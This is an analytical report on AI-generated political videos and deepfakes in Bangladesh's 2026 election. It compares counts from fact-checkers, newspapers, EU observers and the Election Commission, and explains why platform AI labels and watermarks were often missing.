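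The people behind the page Jamaat Shibir Supporters told Toma that supporters and activists had started the campaign on their own. Jamaat's denial of any organised campaign in June 2025 was less clear, because its publicity chief, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, credited "local media cells" as well as supporters, and such cells could well be part of the party. He added that Jamaat planned to use AI officially once its manifesto was ready. Toma also found several of the clips on the page of Ishaq Khondoker, a member of Jamaat's central council and an expected candidate. He helped spread them, but that doesn't mean the party ordered them.

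By January, Zubair was telling Prothom Alo that AI attacks and disinformation targeted his party, Jamaat, more than any other. Bubun and Ayon's figures don't support this claim. They counted 27 items against the BNP and 26 against Jamaat, though their collection was small. They approached two pro-BNP accounts, Next Insight Network and Engr. Jahirul Islam Tom, but neither replied.

Nobody has published proof that either party controlled the unofficial pages, and the investigations were not designed to find it. Bubun and Ayon judged a page's leaning from its 30 most recent posts. The article in Dawn, which used the same watchlist and method, says its researchers did not examine official party links. Payment records, internal messages or administrators' names could show who controlled the pages, but Facebook's public information rarely includes such evidence. It does name Jamaat as responsible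 for the page of one of the party's members of parliament, as Das found in *Meta bars elected officials from earning, but 13 Bangladeshi MPs can monetize*. For Uttorbongo, Dismislab could report only the number and locations of the page's administrators.

Money may explain some of the pages as well as politics does. Meta, which owns Facebook, pays selected accounts through Content Monetization, an invitation-only programme, and publishes a list of those enrolled. Listed accounts are eligible to earn money but may not have earned any. *Dismislab finds government agencies earning on Facebook despite Meta’s monetisation policy* (2026) reports that the programme fully replaced Meta's older schemes for video on 31 August 2025 and also pays for photos and text. It was therefore running throughout the campaign.

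In a rare example of the sums involved, Das reports that Hasnat Abdullah, an NCP member of parliament, showed viewers that he had earned $330 from an image with millions of views and $40 from a video. We can't infer from these figures what Uttorbongo earned, if anything, because payment doesn't depend on views alone. But they suggest that a page with several viral posts could earn a useful income for someone working from home.

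Meta's rules bar parties, candidates and elected officials from the programme, though Das found 13 verified accounts of Bangladeshi members of parliament still enrolled. The rules don't exclude unofficial pages that support a party. A history of false posts doesn't reliably keep a page out either. Researchers at WHAT TO FIX, a Dutch group that studies payments by platforms, looked at 290 Facebook pages, each fact-checked at least ten times by Meta's partners. Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Report*.

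None of this proves that Meta paid the pages in Dismislab's count. The administrator did not say where the income came from, and it could have been YouTube advertising or a private sponsor. Searching Meta's list for the 21 pages would show whether they were enrolled, and WHAT TO FIX's archive of the list would show how long they had been.

Some makers may have had no political aim. Munmun, also writing for Dismislab, found Facebook pages in Zaima Rahman's name with inflated follower counts, and groups that shared AI-generated videos promising cash. One page called "Zaima Rahman 1M" had 5,500 followers. In one widely shared clip, her likeness offers viewers 20,000 taka and asks them to leave their mobile numbers in the comments. Its maker may have wanted followers or phone numbers more than votes for the BNP.

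Awami League supporters also used AI, mostly against the interim government and the student leaders. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described one person in the northern district of Gaibandha who had used 29 accounts on the company's model, Claude, to write at least 300 false stories in Bangla for videos favouring the party. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded the work. It shut the operation down sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, so it is unclear whether the stories were circulating during the campaign.

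## Other counts of AI content in the campaign

Dismislab's January count was one of several. The other totals range from a few dozen items to 86,000, mainly because the people counting looked in different places and counted different things.

### June 2025: the videos in one researcher's feed

From 18 to 28 June 2025, Toma saved every AI-generated campaign video that appeared in her public Facebook feeds. After she removed repeats, 70 videos remained, with more than 23 million views and over a million reactions in total. None had an AI label.

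That is an average of about 328,000 views per video, but a typical AI campaign video probably had far fewer, since feeds are more likely to show posts that are already popular. Toma mentions three clips with 3.5 million, 1.9 million and 1.2 million views. If all three were among the 70, they accounted for more than a quarter of the views.

A feed also adapts to its user, so someone who watches AI campaign videos for work will probably see more of them, and perhaps more from whichever party's clips she watched first. Toma sorted the videos by party, using their language, watermarks, symbols and page profiles, but published no totals for each party. Besides videos for the two main parties, she found some for the NCP, the Awami League and Islami Andolan Bangladesh, another Islamist party. Her study is good evidence that these videos reached a large audience eight months before the vote, but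 it can't show which party's supporters made the most.

Toma also searched TikTok for party names and symbols and sampled 26 videos. Nine had no visible AI notice. The other 17 had the line "This information is AI-generated and may return results that are not relevant" under them. She thought TikTok had probably added it after its systems detected the videos.

The wording suggests that the notice wasn't about the video itself. Search tools "return results", so it may have referred to AI-written text or suggested searches that TikTok placed below the video. The label for uploaders, as Toma describes it, says that the creator labelled the post as AI-generated. If the 17 notices had nothing to do with the videos, all 26 videos were unlabelled, like the 50 TikTok uploads in the January count. Checking whether the same line appears under ordinary camera footage would help test this.

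The January method didn't depend on one person's feed, so it would have found more videos than the June method even if output hadn't changed. The difference between June's 70 videos and January's 807 uploads therefore doesn't show that output grew more than elevenfold.

### The Daily Star's watchlist

Bubun and Ayon drew their 97 AI-generated items from a Daily Star watchlist of 615 Facebook pages, profiles and public groups that might spread disinformation, hate speech or similar material. The newspaper had compiled the list from its own monitoring, keyword searches and tips from fact-checkers. Between 14 December 2025 and 14 January 2026, the reporters found AI content on only 19 of the accounts: 11 pages, six profiles and two groups.

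Accounts that favoured Jamaat posted 50 of the items, those that favoured the BNP posted 30, and those that favoured the Awami League posted 17. The Awami League items differed from the invented voters that dominated the other two groups. Five claimed that Donald Trump, the United States or the United Nations wanted the party in the election, and one of these used Trump's voice.

The 97 items drew 1.6 million engagements within 24 hours of posting. Uttorbongo Television's 14 videos drew more than 1.06 million of these, or about 64%. They averaged roughly 76,000 engagements each, compared with about 7,000 for the other 83 items. Engagement with pro-BNP items was also concentrated, with 97% going to one page, Next Insight Network. The 17 pro-Awami League items drew 11,800 engagements in total, 59% of which went to a single account, Shipon Islam.

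Bubun and Ayon conclude that pro-Jamaat accounts dominated both output and reach. Uttorbongo and three other pro-Jamaat pages took 78% of all engagement, which leaves at most 21% for pro-BNP posts. This large lead in reach depended heavily on Uttorbongo. Without that page, the other three would have had about 40% of the remaining engagement, and the percentages aren't enough to tell whether pro-BNP posts would have had more.

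The pro-Jamaat lead in output may partly reflect the watchlist. According to Dawn's reprint of The Daily Star's wider investigation, 25.57% of the watched accounts (about 157) favoured Jamaat and 14.5% (about 89) favoured the BNP. That works out to 0.32 AI items per pro-Jamaat account and 0.34 per pro-BNP account, so a list with equal numbers from each side might have produced nearly equal totals. The two sides may still not have been equally active, because the newspaper says it chose accounts without regard to party, and Jamaat may have had more supporters running such pages.

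Weekly output rose from nine items in the first week to 33 in the last. An increase is plausible as an election approaches, but the numbers are so small that one or two busy pages, such as the newly political Uttorbongo, could account for much of it.

The reporters examined each item by eye and ran it through DeepFake-O-Meter. They report scores of 88% to 99% for 91 items and 73% to 79% for four. One image scored 31%, but they kept it because their inspection had convinced them it was synthetic. These counts add up to 96, so one item is missing. The reporters don't say which of the site's detectors produced the scores, or how real videos from the same pages scored.

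Bubun and Ayon call the 97 items "deepfakes and cheapfakes", so some may not be AI-generated. They also warn that the 97 are not a complete inventory. The Daily Star's count may have missed videos from the Uttorbongo page, for example, since it includes only 14 from that page and Dismislab examined 35 at around the same time.

The wider investigation used the same watchlist and month but covered every kind of disinformation. It found 220 posts, of which 58, about a quarter, were deepfakes or other AI-generated content. Of those 58, 27 came from pro-Jamaat accounts, 17 from pro-BNP accounts and 14 from pro-Awami League accounts. Forged documents and invented quotations were more common, with 75 cases.

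Many of the 58 AI posts are probably also among the 97. The smaller number may be because the reporters left out AI videos that gave an opinion without making a false claim. But the article describes nearly 59% of the 220 posts as "manipulative", so the boundary between the two collections isn't clear.

Pro-Jamaat accounts drew 90.68% of the more than 2 million engagements on the 220 posts, compared with 5.13% for pro-Awami League accounts and 3.57% for pro-BNP accounts. Dawn says half of the posts came from pro-Jamaat accounts, but its figure is 96 out of 220, or 44%. The gap between the groups was much wider in engagement than in number of posts.

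### The EU observers' 173 videos

The EU Election Observation Mission found 173 AI-generated political videos. More than half promoted Jamaat and a fifth promoted the BNP. The observers don't say what the rest, up to three in ten, were about.

Their work is the best check on whether The Daily Star's watchlist created the pro-Jamaat lead, because they deliberately followed similar numbers of accounts on each side. On Facebook, they monitored 91 official accounts for the BNP and 97 for Jamaat and the NCP, plus 60 unofficial accounts for each alliance. On TikTok, they followed 51 fan and unofficial accounts for the BNP and 48 for its rivals. In total, they tracked some 900 Facebook pages and nearly 300 TikTok accounts and recorded more than 500,000 posts. If all 173 videos came from these accounts, unequal numbers of accounts can't explain why Jamaat had more than twice as many videos as the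 BNP.

The observers don't confirm that the videos came from there. They used software to sort posts by topic and checked a sample by hand. They also looked for popular TikTok videos under selected hashtags. Their annex explains how they chose accounts but not how they recognised AI-generated videos. It also gives no dates for the 173, though most of the monitoring covered the campaign.

The report gives two totals for the same videos. The main text lists 23 million views and 478,000 shares, while the annex lists about 27.8 million views, nearly 490,000 shares, 2 million likes and 45,000 comments. The observers may have updated only one set of figures, though it would be slightly odd for an update to leave views 21% higher in the annex and shares less than 3% higher. Until the mission explains the difference, "23 to 28 million views" is the safest description. That is an average of 133,000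 to 161,000 views per video, less than half the average in Toma's feed.

In the main text, the observers say the figures show "potential artificial amplification", meaning that fake or coordinated accounts may have inflated them. There was about one share for every 48 views, or one for every 57 on the annex's figures. The observers don't give the same ratio for ordinary videos from the same accounts, which readers would need to judge whether this one is suspicious.

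The pro-Jamaat videos got "significantly higher" engagement, according to the annex. But Jamaat's side led online with or without AI. The observers found that Jamaat and the NCP together received 129 million views, compared with 13 million for the BNP, and they attribute the lead to a well-organised network of influencers and pages posing as news outlets. That network could spread a pro-Jamaat AI video like any other post, so the video's success doesn't show that AI made it persuasive.

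### The Election Commission's 86,000 items

The Election Commission gave by far the largest figure. In DigiBanglaTech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026), officials say the commission identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation between the announcement of the election schedule and 2 February. They classed 36,000 as violent or hateful. The data came from eMonitor+, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) monitoring platform.

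The United Nations' *Factsheet on UN support to the 13th National Parliamentary Elections of Bangladesh* (2026), a primary source dated 8 February, gives a very similar number but describes it differently. It reports more than 93,430 posts "processed and analyzed by Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Monitors" up to 3 February. AI helped examine the posts, but the United Nations does not say that AI made them or that all of them were false.

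Most likely, someone changed "posts analysed by AI" to "posts generated by AI" as the figure passed from the platform to officials and then to the press. But the two numbers differ by 7,430 posts, which is more than the one day between their cut-off dates would explain, since the platform had averaged about 1,600 posts a day. The 86,000 could be an older reading of the same counter, or a subset of posts that the software had marked in some way.

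UNDP used the same platform for Nepal's election in March 2026 and published much more about how it worked. According to UNDP's *Use of Online Platforms in the Election of the House of Representatives* (2026), staff drew up 274 keywords in Nepali and English. The software collected posts that matched them, processed 173,030 in all, and then looked for hate speech and identity-based violence. People judged whether posts were disinformation, because UNDP thought this required an understanding of context that the software lacked.

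The human monitors in Nepal analysed 417 posts, some of which they had found themselves, and identified AI-generated or AI-altered content in 120. They had picked posts that looked harmful, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common AI content was, but they do show roughly how many posts a small team can check. UNDP's *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal’s 2026 Elections* (2026) describes software that processes most of the posts and people who verify a smaller sample.

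If UNDP set up the platform the same way in Bangladesh, the software could not have identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation. The setup may have differed, since UNDP adapts the platform to each country and the Bangladeshi fact sheet lists misinformation among the trends the platform tracked. But the fact sheet does not support the claim that AI made the posts.

Another monitoring project suggests that few posts in such a large collection may be about misinformation. Build Up's *Bangladesh* (2026) describes how the peacebuilding organisation gathered 224,000 items from Facebook, TikTok and X between 1 and 15 February, a period that included the vote, and classified 108,000 of them. Build Up's *Understanding Digital Narratives and Behaviors Ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) lists 4,780 items, about 4% of those classified, under misinformation and disinformation.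 Some of these may be posts that complained about false claims. Build Up used its own categories and did not count AI-generated content, so its rate can't be applied directly to eMonitor+. But the rate makes it hard to believe that 86,000 of eMonitor+'s roughly 93,000 posts were false.

DigiBanglaTech also reports that 89.88% of the items came from Facebook and 10.12% from X. These add up to 100%, so the data contained nothing from TikTok or YouTube, where Dismislab found 231 AI-generated uploads from nine channels and accounts. In Nepal, the automatic collection also missed TikTok, but staff added TikTok posts by hand, and these made up 41% of the harmful posts they analysed. Because the Bangladeshi percentages cover only Facebook and X, they can't show that Facebook was the main source of AI misinformation.

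### Cases that fact-checkers investigated

Two further counts are based on published fact-checks. Raso (2026), in *2026 election misinformation trends*, combined fact-checks by nine organisations from 11 December to 20 February. They debunked 1,185 separate political falsehoods, of which 528 concerned the election. About 12% of the election falsehoods, or some 63, involved AI, as did 150 of the full 1,185.

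This count includes each falsehood once, however many people posted it. A fact-checker has investigated every case and published the reasons, but fact-checkers choose what to investigate, and they have little reason to check a video of an invented villager who merely says she likes the scales. Many of the videos in Dismislab's January count would never have been included in this one.

These figures also show a much gentler rise than The Daily Star saw on its watchlist. Raso's percentages imply that the fact-checkers found about 1.8 AI cases a day before nominations opened, 1.4 during nominations and 2.4 during the official campaign. In the 48 hours before the vote they found 11, more than twice the campaign's daily rate. Raso contrasts this small number with the surge in other falsehoods, but AI content increased along with them and remained about a tenth of the total.

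Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) gives a smaller count, 72 AI cases between December and February. It reports that 47 targeted the BNP, 13 Jamaat and six the Awami League. Bubun and Ayon, by contrast, found almost equal numbers aimed at the two main parties.

One reason may be how a target is defined. Global Voices describes the 47 cases as an assault on the BNP, yet its examples include fake pictures of Tarique Rahman digging in a field and shaking hands with children, which would be more likely to help him than hurt him. It is safer to say that the 47 cases involved the BNP. The 72 also include 20 fake quotations, many of them on photocards. Global Voices describes these as AI-edited, although an ordinary image editor can change the words on a photocard.

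### What the counts have in common

The table sets the counts side by side, with Dismislab's January figure included for comparison.

| Count | Period | Platforms | How items were chosen | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, Facebook | 18–28 June 2025 | Facebook | One researcher's feeds | Distinct videos | 70 |
| Toma, TikTok | June 2025 | TikTok | Search for party names and symbols | Videos | 26 |
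| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December–14 January | Facebook | AI content from a watchlist of 615 accounts | Posts, mostly videos | 97 |
| Dawn | Mid-December to mid-January | Facebook | Disinformation from the same watchlist | Posts | 58 with AI, out of 220 |
| Dismislab's January count | 1–15 January | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | All AI videos from 21 pages known for them, and their linked accounts | Uploads | 807 |
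| EU Election Observation Mission | Campaign, exact dates not given | Mainly Facebook and TikTok | Monitoring of accounts balanced between the two alliances | Videos | 173 |
| Raso | 11 December–20 February | Several | Fact-checks by nine organisations | Distinct falsehoods | 150 with AI, out of 1,185 |
| Global Voices | December–February | Several | Published fact-checks | Cases | 72 |
| Election Commission | 11 December–2 February | Facebook and X | Collection by eMonitor+ | Posts, not shown to be AI-made | 86,000 |

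Adding the totals would count many items more than once. A video that Uttorbongo posted in the first half of January could appear in The Daily Star's 97, Dismislab's 807, the EU observers' 173 and, if someone debunked it, Raso's 150. The two counts of fact-checks probably share many cases, as do the two from The Daily Star. The units differ too, since Raso counts falsehoods and Dismislab counts uploads.

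Ranking the counts doesn't make sense either. Dismislab's total is more than four times the EU observers', but Dismislab looked at pages known for AI video, while the observers mostly followed parties, candidates, news outlets and influencers. The dates also don't line up well enough to show a trend. None of the counts estimates how much AI content Bangladeshi voters saw overall.

The audience figures also measure different things. Toma and the EU observers report views, while The Daily Star reports reactions, comments and shares from the first day only. The EU annex shows about 11 views for each reaction, comment or share. At that rate, The Daily Star's 1.6 million engagements would mean roughly 18 million views, but the true number could be far from this because some of the items were images and the two groups measured at different times.

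Some findings recur despite these differences. Pro-Jamaat accounts posted more AI content than pro-BNP accounts in both of The Daily Star's collections, and videos promoting Jamaat outnumbered those promoting the BNP in the EU observers' collection. The observers' result deserves the most weight because they balanced their selection of accounts. The newspaper and the observers also both found that pro-Jamaat material drew more engagement. Neither Dismislab study gives totals by party, so neither can be used to check these findings.

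In the two studies that covered all kinds of falsehoods, a minority were made with AI, about a quarter on The Daily Star's watchlist and an eighth among Raso's fact-checks. More than half of the election falsehoods in Raso's collection were photocards.

There is strong evidence that a few pages drew most of the engagement, but it comes mainly from The Daily Star, which found that one page led on the pro-Jamaat side and another on the pro-BNP side. Its reporters stopped collecting data on 14 January, eight days before official campaigning began. The EU observers kept monitoring until the vote but published no figures for the individual accounts behind their 173 videos.

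## Fact-checks of deepfakes used against candidates

In the last day before the polls closed, at least two deepfakes showed independent candidates quitting the race and asking their supporters to vote for a rival. Real candidates, unlike invented voters, can deny what a video shows them saying, so fact-checkers were able to disprove both videos before voting ended, though perhaps not before some people had voted.

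### Two false withdrawals in Khagrachhari

Samiran Dewan and Dharmajyoti Chakma stood as independents in Khagrachhari, a constituency in the south-eastern hills. On polling day, Facebook posts claimed that each had withdrawn in favour of the other. *Dueling false claims circulate about Khagrachhari candidates’ withdrawal*, by Neeti Chakma, describes how Dismislab checked the claims.

A profile called Lt. Colonel PB posted that Dharmajyoti Chakma had pulled out at the last moment to support Dewan. The post included a photocard with the name of CHTNews, a news site for the hill region. Dismislab found a CHTNews post from the same day that called the card a fake. On his Facebook page, Dharmajyoti Chakma also dismissed the claim as a rumour and asked people to vote for the horse, his ballot symbol.

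A page called Gen‑Z Fighter spread the opposite claim with a deepfake. In the video, which is almost three minutes long, a man who looks like Dewan says he has talked to his supporters and decided to withdraw. He apologises to them and urges all hill people to vote for the horse. Another page, Vote for Unity, Vote Dharma Jyoti Chakma, posted a 44-second clip of the video.

Dismislab found that the voice in the video sounded inconsistent, and DeepFake-O-Meter gave a 100% probability that AI had made it, though the site's detectors can be wrong even when their scores are high. A video posted at 11:09 that morning by a verified page, Samiran Dewan Support Forum, was better evidence. In it, Dewan said he was healthy and visiting polling centres, which a candidate who had just quit would have little reason to do.

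Voting ran from 7:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. Dismislab staff rejected the claim about Dharmajyoti Chakma at 11:58 a.m. in *Election 2026 DisInfo live* (2026), a running log of short fact-checks. They rejected both claims there at 12:47 p.m., more than halfway through the voting day. The full article appeared in Bengali two days after the election.

The 12:47 entry originally included a post from the page Indigenous Voice–CHT, which staff had mistakenly used as an example of the false claim. The post had mentioned rumours of a withdrawal but had not announced one. Dismislab replaced the screenshot and apologised after the people behind the page complained.

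The page that shared the short clip supported Dharmajyoti Chakma, and he stood to gain if Dewan's voters believed it. That doesn't prove he or his campaign ordered the video or knew about it. Anyone can open a page in a candidate's name, and this one may have copied the clip from Gen‑Z Fighter. Spreading false election content was an offence, so it would be serious to accuse the wrong person.

Dismislab did not identify the maker. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs Dismislab's owner, Digitally Right, said in Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* (2026) that it was not difficult to find the accounts that spread disinformation, but that fact-checkers could not carry out the investigations needed to learn who was behind them.

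### Narayanganj-2 and the videos of 2024

The other deepfake showed Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent in Narayanganj-2, withdrawing in favour of the BNP's candidate, Nazrul Islam Azad. Dismislab published its check at 11:42 p.m. on 11 February, less than eight hours before voting began. Google's SynthID detector flagged the video as generated or edited with AI. Dismislab's staff also found several videos in which Angur called the story a rumour.

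Rahman, in *Night of rumours*, describes a counter-claim that soon appeared in a Facebook group, saying Azad had withdrawn to support Angur. In both constituencies, voters who saw the two opposite claims had some reason to distrust them, but those who saw only one did not.

Bangladesh had seen almost the same trick in the previous election, on 7 January 2024. A video appeared to show Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in Gaibandha-1, withdrawing in favour of Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. Raso reported in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* that the video's maker had used AI to animate a picture from Nigar's Facebook profile. The lips didn't match the words, the voice was unlike hers, and new photographs showed her visiting polling centres.

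The story was believable because the Awami League had already withdrawn its own candidate there under a deal with the Jatiya Party. According to the caption, Nigar was stepping aside out of respect for the prime minister's decision. Some people left comments such as "Good news", which Raso took as a sign that many believed the video. This is weak evidence, because a rival's supporters could have written the same comments to make the video look genuine.

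A similar deepfake showed Beauty Begum, an independent in Bogura-2, withdrawing. Aman (2024) points out in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that the two videos had remarkably similar wording and that the Facebook pages that spread them had opened on the same day. In both seats, the Awami League had no candidate and the main rival came from the Jatiya Party. The same person or group probably made both videos, but this evidence doesn't show who they were.

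Nigar won her seat, while Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM (2024) concluded that it may be impossible to tell how the video affected Begum's vote count.

### Why false withdrawals appear so late

A deepfake of a candidate withdrawing only has to fool people until they vote. Even loyal supporters who believe it have a reason to choose someone else, because a vote for a candidate who has quit is wasted. The video can therefore change their votes without changing their opinion of either candidate, and in it the faked candidate tells them whom to vote for instead.

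If the same video appeared two weeks earlier, the candidate could deny it at rallies and journalists could ask about it. On the last night, the candidate has only a few hours to reach the people who saw the fake. Prateek Waghre, then head of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, told BOOM that platforms were unlikely to respond to such videos in time, partly because detection was far from perfect.

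Fact-checkers worked faster in 2026, but their reach was limited. The EU observers report that three groups published about 70 fact-checks and analyses of viral incidents on election day, reaching some four million people on Facebook. That was roughly one in 18 of the platform's Bangladeshi users, and many of them probably lived outside the constituencies that a particular rumour concerned.

All four candidates in these deepfakes were independents, with no party headquarters to issue denials for them. False withdrawal claims made without AI also targeted party candidates, and sometimes built on real confusion. In Chattogram-8, Jamaat supported the NCP's candidate, Jubairul Hasan Arif, but its own candidate had failed to withdraw his nomination. Posts then claimed that Arif had stepped aside for the Jamaat candidate, and Arif had to hold a press conference to deny it. In Jamalpur-3, posts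 claimed that a candidate was too ill to continue. He was in hospital but had not withdrawn.

Between 10:28 p.m. on 11 February and 12:47 p.m. the next day, Dismislab rejected reports that eight candidates in seven constituencies had withdrawn. Only the claims about Angur and Dewan involved AI-generated video. The others spread without AI, through forged photocards and ordinary posts. A deepfake adds the candidate's face and voice, but a strange voice or a watermark can also reveal that it is fake.

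### Politicians' families, Hasina and a murder suspect

Some deepfakes used the family of Tarique Rahman, the BNP leader. *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives* (Raso, 2026) describes an AI-generated video in which his wife, Zubaida Rahman, asks for votes for the BNP and offers financial help on behalf of their daughter, Zaima. Munmun found that a page called Zaima Rahman Official had shared a similar video.

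It is hard to tell whether the Zubaida Rahman video was meant to help the BNP. Some viewers might welcome the money, while others might conclude that the party was buying votes.

A deepfake of Khaleda Zia, Tarique's mother, was more clearly hostile to the party. Afreen, another Dismislab fact-checker, examined a YouTube video from 7 December 2025 that had more than 300,000 views. In it, Khaleda appears to speak from hospital, saying she may not return and asking people not to vote for any extortionist. She doesn't name a party, but opponents regularly accused the BNP of extortion, so anyone who believed the video could take it as a warning against her own party.

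Other fakes made Khaleda Zia look healthier than she was. In *Images showing Khaleda Zia walking are AI-generated*, Munmun found such pictures on an unverified page that used Zaima's name and credited Zubaida's care for the recovery. The pictures flattered the family but also misled voters about whether the BNP's then leader was well enough to lead.

Sheikh Hasina could not stand in the election, but people made deepfakes of her too. Global Voices describes videos in which she appears to speak from exile in India, making statements she never made. In another video, Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia, seems to endorse her as Bangladesh's legitimate leader.

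The Mahathir video favoured the Awami League, as did nearly all the earlier AI content about the party in BanglaFact's *AI-Generated Online Content Targeting Political Parties, Government, and Security Forces* (2025). It examined 71 items from July to September 2025, and those about other parties were mostly negative. BanglaFact belongs to the state-run Press Institute of Bangladesh. Its staff chose items they thought likely to have political or social influence, so the sample doesn't measure how common pro-Awami League content was overall.

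In mid-December, days after a gunman fatally shot the activist Sharif Osman Hadi, a picture appeared to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union, having tea with the alleged attacker. The fact-checking group FactWatch determined that the picture was AI-generated, according to Global Voices. Later posts falsely claimed that Kayem would run for the seat Hadi had planned to contest.

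### Sexualised fakes of women candidates

A sexualised fake can humiliate a woman even if all its viewers know it is fake. Activate Rights, a non-profit organisation, studied online content from 11 December 2025 to 16 February 2026 and found that people had used AI to make explicit images of women candidates. It also found that women, who made up only 4% of candidates, faced a disproportionate amount of online abuse. These findings appear in *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026), a summary of a Daily Star article by the Indian news agency IANS. The summary doesn't give the number of images or of women targeted.

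An earlier study by Activate Rights covered 64 fact-checks from August 2024 to September 2025. The researchers identified 17 women as targets of persistent abuse, including deepfakes, sexual rumours and forged photocards, according to Prothom Alo's *Online violence against women increases with their presence in political space*. Thirteen were prominent themselves, including three NCP leaders and one from the BNP. The other four were relatives of prominent men.

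The researchers included only cases that fact-checkers had verified and that had spread across platforms, so the true number of women targeted was probably higher. The study isn't entirely independent of Dismislab's work, because Minhaj Aman, who leads research at Activate Rights, previously led research at Dismislab.

One woman told the researchers that she had to think carefully about every public statement and appearance. The researchers concluded that such attacks discourage other women from entering politics. Interviews can show how this happens, but they can't measure how many women stay out because of it. Parties also kept women off the ballot by not nominating them. The EU observers report that the BNP nominated ten women, the NCP two and Jamaat none.

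Careless reporting of a fact-check can spread a fake further. In July 2025, someone used AI to alter a photograph of Tasnim Jara, then an NCP leader, so that she appeared in clothing that would invite criticism. Fatema Tabasum of Dismislab reports that two national newspapers covered the fact-check with photocards whose headlines mentioned the picture but did not say it was fake, so anyone who read only the headline could have thought the picture was real.

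Police records contain very little of this abuse. The EU observers found that only one activist had filed a complaint and that most women candidates who experienced such abuse apparently told only the media. They attribute this to low trust in the police's ability to investigate. They also found that few people knew online harassment was a punishable offence.

### Tallies of fact-checks

Before the vote, Dismislab tallied the nine organisations' fact-checks and found 50 false claims about the election between mid-October and mid-November 2025, 63 in the following month and 89 between 16 December and 15 January. Raso explains that the 89 claims came from 103 published fact-checks because several organisations sometimes investigated the same claim.

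The 89 claims covered all kinds of election misinformation over a month. In just the second half of that month, Dismislab counted 807 AI-generated uploads on the pages it monitored. Even if many of those uploads were copies, most of the videos can't have had a fact-check of their own. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so their totals don't measure how much AI content was online.

Totals also depend on what each group counts as election-related. Rumor Scanner's *521 cases of Misinformation Identified in December* includes 110 cases about the election. Rumor Scanner was one of Dismislab's nine sources, yet its December election count exceeds Dismislab's combined total for either of the month-long periods that overlap December. Prothom Alo reported that Rumor Scanner found 1,441 cases of misinformation on all subjects from October to December 2025, 956 of them political.

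AI also accounted for a minority of FactWatch's cases. The group's research coordinator analysed 94 that it had debunked between 11 December and 17 February. Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026) gives these shares:

| Method | Share of FactWatch's 94 cases |
|---|---|
| Invented claims with no source material | 31% |
| Old or out-of-context material | 24% |
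| Forged photocards | 21% |
| AI-generated content | 16% |
| Edited excerpts | 6% |

By these figures, about 15 cases involved AI, and about 42 were forged photocards, old material, or material taken out of context. The article calls the 94 cases part of a coordinated operation, but separate posts can all be false without the people behind them having worked together.

Raso found a much larger share of photocards, 54.5% of 528 election falsehoods. Raso sorted its cases by format, whereas FactWatch sorted by method and may have put a photocard with an invented quotation under "invented claims". Videos of all kinds made up another 30.3% of Raso's cases, including AI-generated clips, old footage, and recordings of security drills with false captions. For example, a video of an army drill in Brahmanbaria circulated as proof that people had snatched ballot boxes in Rajshahi, and again as proof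 of the same crime in Dhaka-17.

Global Voices analysed 72 cases of misinformation involving AI. In 49% of them, the fakes invented things that political leaders did, said or experienced. Another 28% were fake quotations. The cases can't be used to estimate AI's share of all misinformation because they were all chosen for involving AI.

Forgeries made without AI could also threaten a candidacy. Someone put NCP leader Nahid Islam's photograph and details into a free template for a passport from Dominica, a Caribbean country. Foreign citizenship could have disqualified him. According to Raso, media outlets later reported that a petitioner had asked the High Court to cancel Islam's candidacy, using a copy of the passport from social media that fact-checkers had already shown to be fake.

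In the 48 hours before the vote, the nine organisations debunked 95 election falsehoods, or about 48 a day, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the official campaign. Part of this increase was probably real, since stories about candidates quitting at the last minute or people seizing ballot boxes tend to spread at the end of a campaign. But fact-checkers were also looking harder, and may have caught some falsehoods they would have missed a month earlier. Dismislab, for example, shared a situation room with the broadcaster Jamuna TV and published short checks late into the night.

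## Why labels were missing on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

In January 2026, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all required a label on realistic AI-generated video, including video of people who don't exist. About 70% of the uploads Dismislab counted had no label. The platforms relied largely on uploaders to declare their use of AI, because the hidden signals that AI tools put in their files often disappear before a platform can read them.

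The unlabelled Facebook video of the village woman who loves the scales can serve as an example of how this happens.

### Hidden signals in the file

The eight-second cuts in her video suggest that the maker joined several Veo 3 clips. If so, each clip left Google's software with a SynthID watermark and possibly Content Credentials, metadata that records which camera, editing program or AI system produced a file. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing the format in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, now oversees it.

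Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, like the date and place of a phone photo. The coalition designed Content Credentials so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but they are easy to remove. A watermark is part of the picture and sound, so it is more likely to survive copying, but a platform needs the right detector to find it.

Some files never have Content Credentials. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested labels in early 2026 and found that Google was adding the credentials more consistently than in October 2025, but that Meta didn't seem to add them to images and videos from its meta.ai tool. Meta instead marks AI images with an IPTC field, according to IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata. Instagram recognised some of those images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

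The maker of the village video then had to join the clips in an editing program. Exporting the result creates a new file, which won't have Content Credentials unless the program supports them. The SynthID watermark is more likely to survive, and Dismislab found it in a finished video from Uttorbongo Television.

Uploading can remove the metadata too. The Washington Post's reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that its Content Credentials identified it as AI-made, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials from the published copy. If someone downloads such a copy from Facebook and posts it on TikTok, TikTok has no credentials to detect. Bangladeshi party supporters shared clips this way, so many of the uploaded files probably had no usable metadata.

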